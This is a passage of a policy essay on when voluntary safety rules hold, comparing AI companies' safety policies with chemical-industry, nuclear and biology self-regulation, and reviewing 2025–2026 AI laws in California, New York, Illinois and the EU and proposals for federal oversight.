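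Mowshowitz's standard for judging such changes seems about right. Companies must be able to relax a rule when they have good evidence against it, or they will never write strict ones. But they should need much better evidence when a model is about to cross the threshold, and should sometimes follow the rule to their real disadvantage even if they now think it is silly. The April clarification meets this standard and the July one arguably does. The removal of the lower research threshold does not, because Anthropic said its difficulty was that it could no longer be sure its models were below that threshold.

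## What makes voluntary rules hold?

Voluntary rules hold best when a well-informed outsider can penalise a breach heavily, or when following the rules causes only a short delay. It also helps if only a few organisations have to agree, though that is rarely enough. New laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union give AI companies stronger reasons to follow their own safety policies. But California and New York still let a company weaken its policy if it publishes a reason.

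### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most of the American public did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of rules that every member had to accept.

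Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes described the kinds of things companies should do but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

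In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They could compare members with non-members because the government required American factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined. The sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

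Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to emissions of chemicals for which a smaller spill legally counted as an emergency. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

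The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same branch, as well as larger and better known. They also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the study controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study therefore found no sign that Responsible Care made its members better, though it doesn't show that the programme made them worse.

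The industry's overall toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and the public to companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

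The study's models explained only a little of the variation in companies' progress, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also measured only emissions, so it could have missed improvements in other areas the codes covered, such as preparing for accidents.

King and Lenox attribute the result to what the programme's members were trying to protect. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch lose their living if the fish run out, so they have a direct interest in making the agreement work. The chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, which they could improve without reducing pollution. A dirty company could join, look like a clean one, and cite its membership if something went wrong.

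The programme later became stricter. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. The improvement depended on public data that the companies had not volunteered.

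### Nuclear operators as hostages

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year to inspect one another. Its inspection teams combine the institute's own staff with experts from other operators. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation, some members resisted the institute during its first five years, but it had more authority after a review by senior executives.

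The institute keeps its reports confidential but has several ways to put pressure on a bad plant. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it shows the operators' chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst at a closed annual meeting. Its grades also affect what an operator pays for insurance. If an operator still won't improve, the institute can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

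Operators also had a financial interest in one another's safety. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Another serious accident might also have turned the public against every plant. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the subject, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

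Safety seems to have improved a great deal. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s, and that the average had fallen to zero by about 2010. Reactors also went from producing about 63% to about 91% of their maximum output. These figures come from James Ellis, who had led the institute and so was not a neutral judge. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and they had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns anyway.

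The inspections could miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten nearly through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, and neither the institute nor the government's inspectors had noticed it.

The nuclear operators had another advantage that AI companies lack. King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition among the operators, so one that closed a plant for repairs didn't have to worry much about losing customers to a less careful rival. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for oil drilling. The commission's co-chairman said any such body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

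### Three requests to biologists

Since Asilomar, biologists have made several more attempts to restrain themselves. Three of them had quite different results.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died. In January 2012 the two scientists and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days.

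The researchers ended up waiting a year, and no breach has come to light. When they ended the pause in January 2013, they said that scientists in the United States or with US funding should keep waiting until the US government had settled its conditions. Those scientists had the strongest reason to wait, because their funder was still deciding.

The pause did not end the dispute about such research. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu viruses and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals. Baskin and colleagues say the accidents and the funding halt seem to show that scientists can't regulate themselves, but think the history of recombinant DNA shows otherwise.

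**Edited embryos.** By 2015 a new tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to change the DNA of a human embryo, and any child born from that embryo could pass on the changes. That December an international summit chaired by David Baltimore, who had helped run Asilomar, said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In 2017 the US National Academies were slightly more permissive, saying trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

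In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent an infected father from passing it on. Several American scientists had known about his plans. Some advised him against going ahead, but none warned the public.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A Russian scientist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he planned something similar, but he does not appear to have done it. Almost everyone followed the norm against creating edited children, but such a norm fails if even one capable person ignores it. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

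**Mirror bacteria.** Many of the molecules in living things could take either a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and resist natural predators such as viruses. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work.

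Some of the signatories had wanted to make mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards one and stopped. That is better evidence of restraint than the Foresight guidelines produced, because Adamala gave up a research project already under way. But nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, which the scientists thought would take at least ten years, so most laboratories gave up nothing by complying with the request. Researchers have since disagreed about which research it should cover. A mirror version of the cell's protein-building machinery might help to make long-lasting drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium.

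### Which conditions matter?

| Case | Who had to comply | Could others see a breach? | Who could punish it? | Planned length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 130 companies at first | Hardly, since the codes set no targets | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Open-ended | No measured benefit among members |
| Nuclear institute | A small group of operators | Yes, through inspections | Insurers, other operators and the regulator | Open-ended | Mostly held |
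| Bird-flu pause | 39 researchers and their laboratories | Usually, on publication | Funders | 60 days | Held for a year |
| Embryo editing | Any suitably equipped clinic | Only after a birth, in practice | Depended on the country | Open-ended | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | A few specialised laboratories | Probably, because the work would take years | Funders | Open-ended | Too early to judge |

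These cases are too few and too different for a proper comparison. They may also be unusually hard, since Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries that the public distrusts. But they give some support to five conditions that help voluntary rules hold.

Having *few actors* makes agreement easier, as it did for the bird-flu researchers and for the biologists in 1974, but it helps less when those actors are competing. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, yet Anthropic dropped its promise to pause largely because the others hadn't made one. Members of a small group can monitor each other more easily, but each also has more to gain from being the only one that doesn't stop.

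*Visible breaches* matter only if the rule is definite enough to break. The chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in the world, and anyone could look up a factory's emissions. But the codes set no limits, so even a very dirty factory might not have been breaking them. The public couldn't read the nuclear institute's reports, but the insurers and chief executives who could act on its grades knew what they were. In He's case, some people knew beforehand but had no clear duty to tell anyone.

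The best long-term results came where someone could punish violators. The nuclear operators' insurers and the NIH, with its power to withhold grants, could both impose penalties without proving a crime in court. King and Lenox suggest that an informed outsider should do the punishing, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. But the biologists in 1974 kept their moratorium for seven months with no formal penalties, and He Jiankui's prison sentence came too late to prevent the births.

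Punishment can also come from people with no official power. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He says these companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He has an obvious reason to think well of this method, but Google's employees did make the company give up Project Maven in 2018. The method depends on employees having more bargaining power than the companies.

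The evidence for a *credible threat of law* is more mixed. The nuclear institute could call on a regulator that had the power to close plants. But chemical companies also adopted Responsible Care when public anger might have led to stricter laws, and the program did little to reduce their emissions. The threat seems to get companies to write rules, but whether they follow them depends more on whether the threat continues and how easily outsiders can catch violations.

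A *short term* helps when nobody can enforce the rule, because waiting 60 days is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a line of work. The bird-flu researchers first agreed to pause for 60 days, then extended the pause with no fixed end date and still kept to it for a year. The short term may have made the pause easier to start, but it doesn't explain why the pause lasted. The nuclear institute has lasted more than four decades, so a rule doesn't need an end date if there is strong pressure to obey it. The embryo norm had neither an end date nor reliable enforcement, and He Jiankui broke it within three years.

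King lists similar features of successful programmes: outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to change the rules. The third is risky with AI companies because a company can change its policy on its own, whereas the NIH loosened its rules in public after its committee had voted.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 turned some of the AI companies' voluntary policies into legal duties at the start of 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these larger developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that they may not make materially false statements about their compliance.

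New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is largely modelled on California's law. The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do so. Most leading developers have signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

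| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Must a company follow its own policy? | Yes | Yes | Signatories of the code promise to |
| May it weaken the policy? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Only if it still meets the Act's requirements |
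| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Before these laws, a company that broke its own policy risked little more than bad publicity. California can now fine a company for "failing to comply with its own framework" even if nobody is hurt, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

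Companies can still easily weaken their policies under California's law. Suppose a company's policy promises six weeks of tests before every launch, and a rival is about to release a better model. If the company launches after two weeks of tests, it breaks the law. But it could change the policy on 1 March to require only "appropriate" testing, launch on 2 March, and publish the new wording and its reasons on 31 March. The law requires the company to justify the change, but nobody has the power to reject a bad justification.

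Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law didn't stop this because the company published the new policy with its reasons. But the law would make it riskier to revise a policy without explanation, as xAI did several times.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for its main duties. If a court had decided that OpenAI broke its own framework by continuing some work on Astra in August 2026, each fine would have been trivial compared with the cost of stopping. The publicity might have hurt more, and a court case could have forced OpenAI to produce documents about its decision.

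Making policies enforceable could make them weaker, because companies' lawyers will prefer promises that are easy to keep. Anthropic gave other reasons for replacing commitments with public goals, so SB 53 may have had nothing to do with that change, but a company that promises only to try faces much less legal risk under the law.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The final law has neither provision. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor's changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The final law does create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott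 and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. With its own staff, the office may come to understand the companies better than a prosecutor who sees them only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois has gone further on checking. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. The Illinois auditors could be the informed outsiders that King and Lenox thought necessary, if they can see enough and don't depend too heavily on the companies that pay them.

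European law provides the largest penalty and the firmest limit on weakening a policy. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Signatories of the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send unredacted copies of their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The company first judges what is acceptable, but the European Commission can challenge that judgement under the Act and can ultimately order the company to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe.

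Price-Anderson makes nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents, but none of these laws does the same for AI companies. A serious accident at one AI company might damage its competitors' reputations, but they might also gain its customers.

### Self-policing in Washington

The federal government has mostly preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks on frontier models. Each company should have its own safety controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

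On paper, this resembles the nuclear institute more than Responsible Care, because it includes outside inspection and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But it creates no legal requirements, and no insurer or regulator backs it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

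In August the White House also decided not to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Without the framework, nobody outside can tell whether a participating company met its terms, though there may be good security reasons for keeping some of the tests secret.

### Should a law set the pace?

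Some people in the industry want the government to do more than enforce the companies' policies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to have these tools before needing them, and did not ask for an immediate halt.

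Dario Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, including for biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay went much further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, sets out the main proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not just when they sell it.
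- A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the models and could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- A model that reached a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching safety and security.
- A new frontier model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.

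Parekh thinks that the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, would amount to "something close to a license to train". This power also resembles Hibbard's 2003 proposal, which included licences and inspectors on design teams. An agency with this power would provide most of what voluntary policies lack, because a company could not decide for itself that its safeguards were good enough or lower the threshold as it got close.

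The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster and faster. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap as a sign of commercial pressure. If each new model had to wait before it could help make the next, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, compared with four for a 90-day wait. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

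On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only after proving their safeguards. According to Parekh, OpenAI's leaders named no role for government and no means of enforcement, so their proposal resembles the promises companies have already revised under pressure from competitors.

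David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that the rules would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. He has a point about fixed costs, because if evaluators and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%.

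Much therefore depends on whom a law covers. In October Sacks criticised a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That could well happen if computing keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays the same. But lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California and New York did by limiting their laws' main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. VandeHei and Allen note that a complete exemption has risks, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

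Other parts of Amodei's plan don't look much like an attempt to protect Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that following the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection through regulation would usually oppose both. The waiting period would also most hurt the companies whose models help most with research, including Anthropic.

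Anthropic would still benefit if its rivals had to pay for safeguards that it already has, but that benefit is hard to separate from the purpose of the law. The companies say they can't slow down alone because a careless rival would overtake them, and any rule that solves this problem will favor careful companies over careless ones. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine the thresholds and exemptions and to make sure that Anthropic isn't the only one drafting them, but it isn't evidence that the companies could keep their promises without a law.

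Sacks thinks the leading AI companies could slow down voluntarily. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to go ahead and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. This view overlooks antitrust law, which may prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Saunders notes that Congress already had an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted, but the House was about to vote instead on who should pay for the companies' electricity connections.

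By early December Congress had passed none of Amodei's proposals. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and senators are preparing a broad AI bill. But as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. For the next two years, AI companies probably have more to fear from state legislatures and the European Commission than from Congress.
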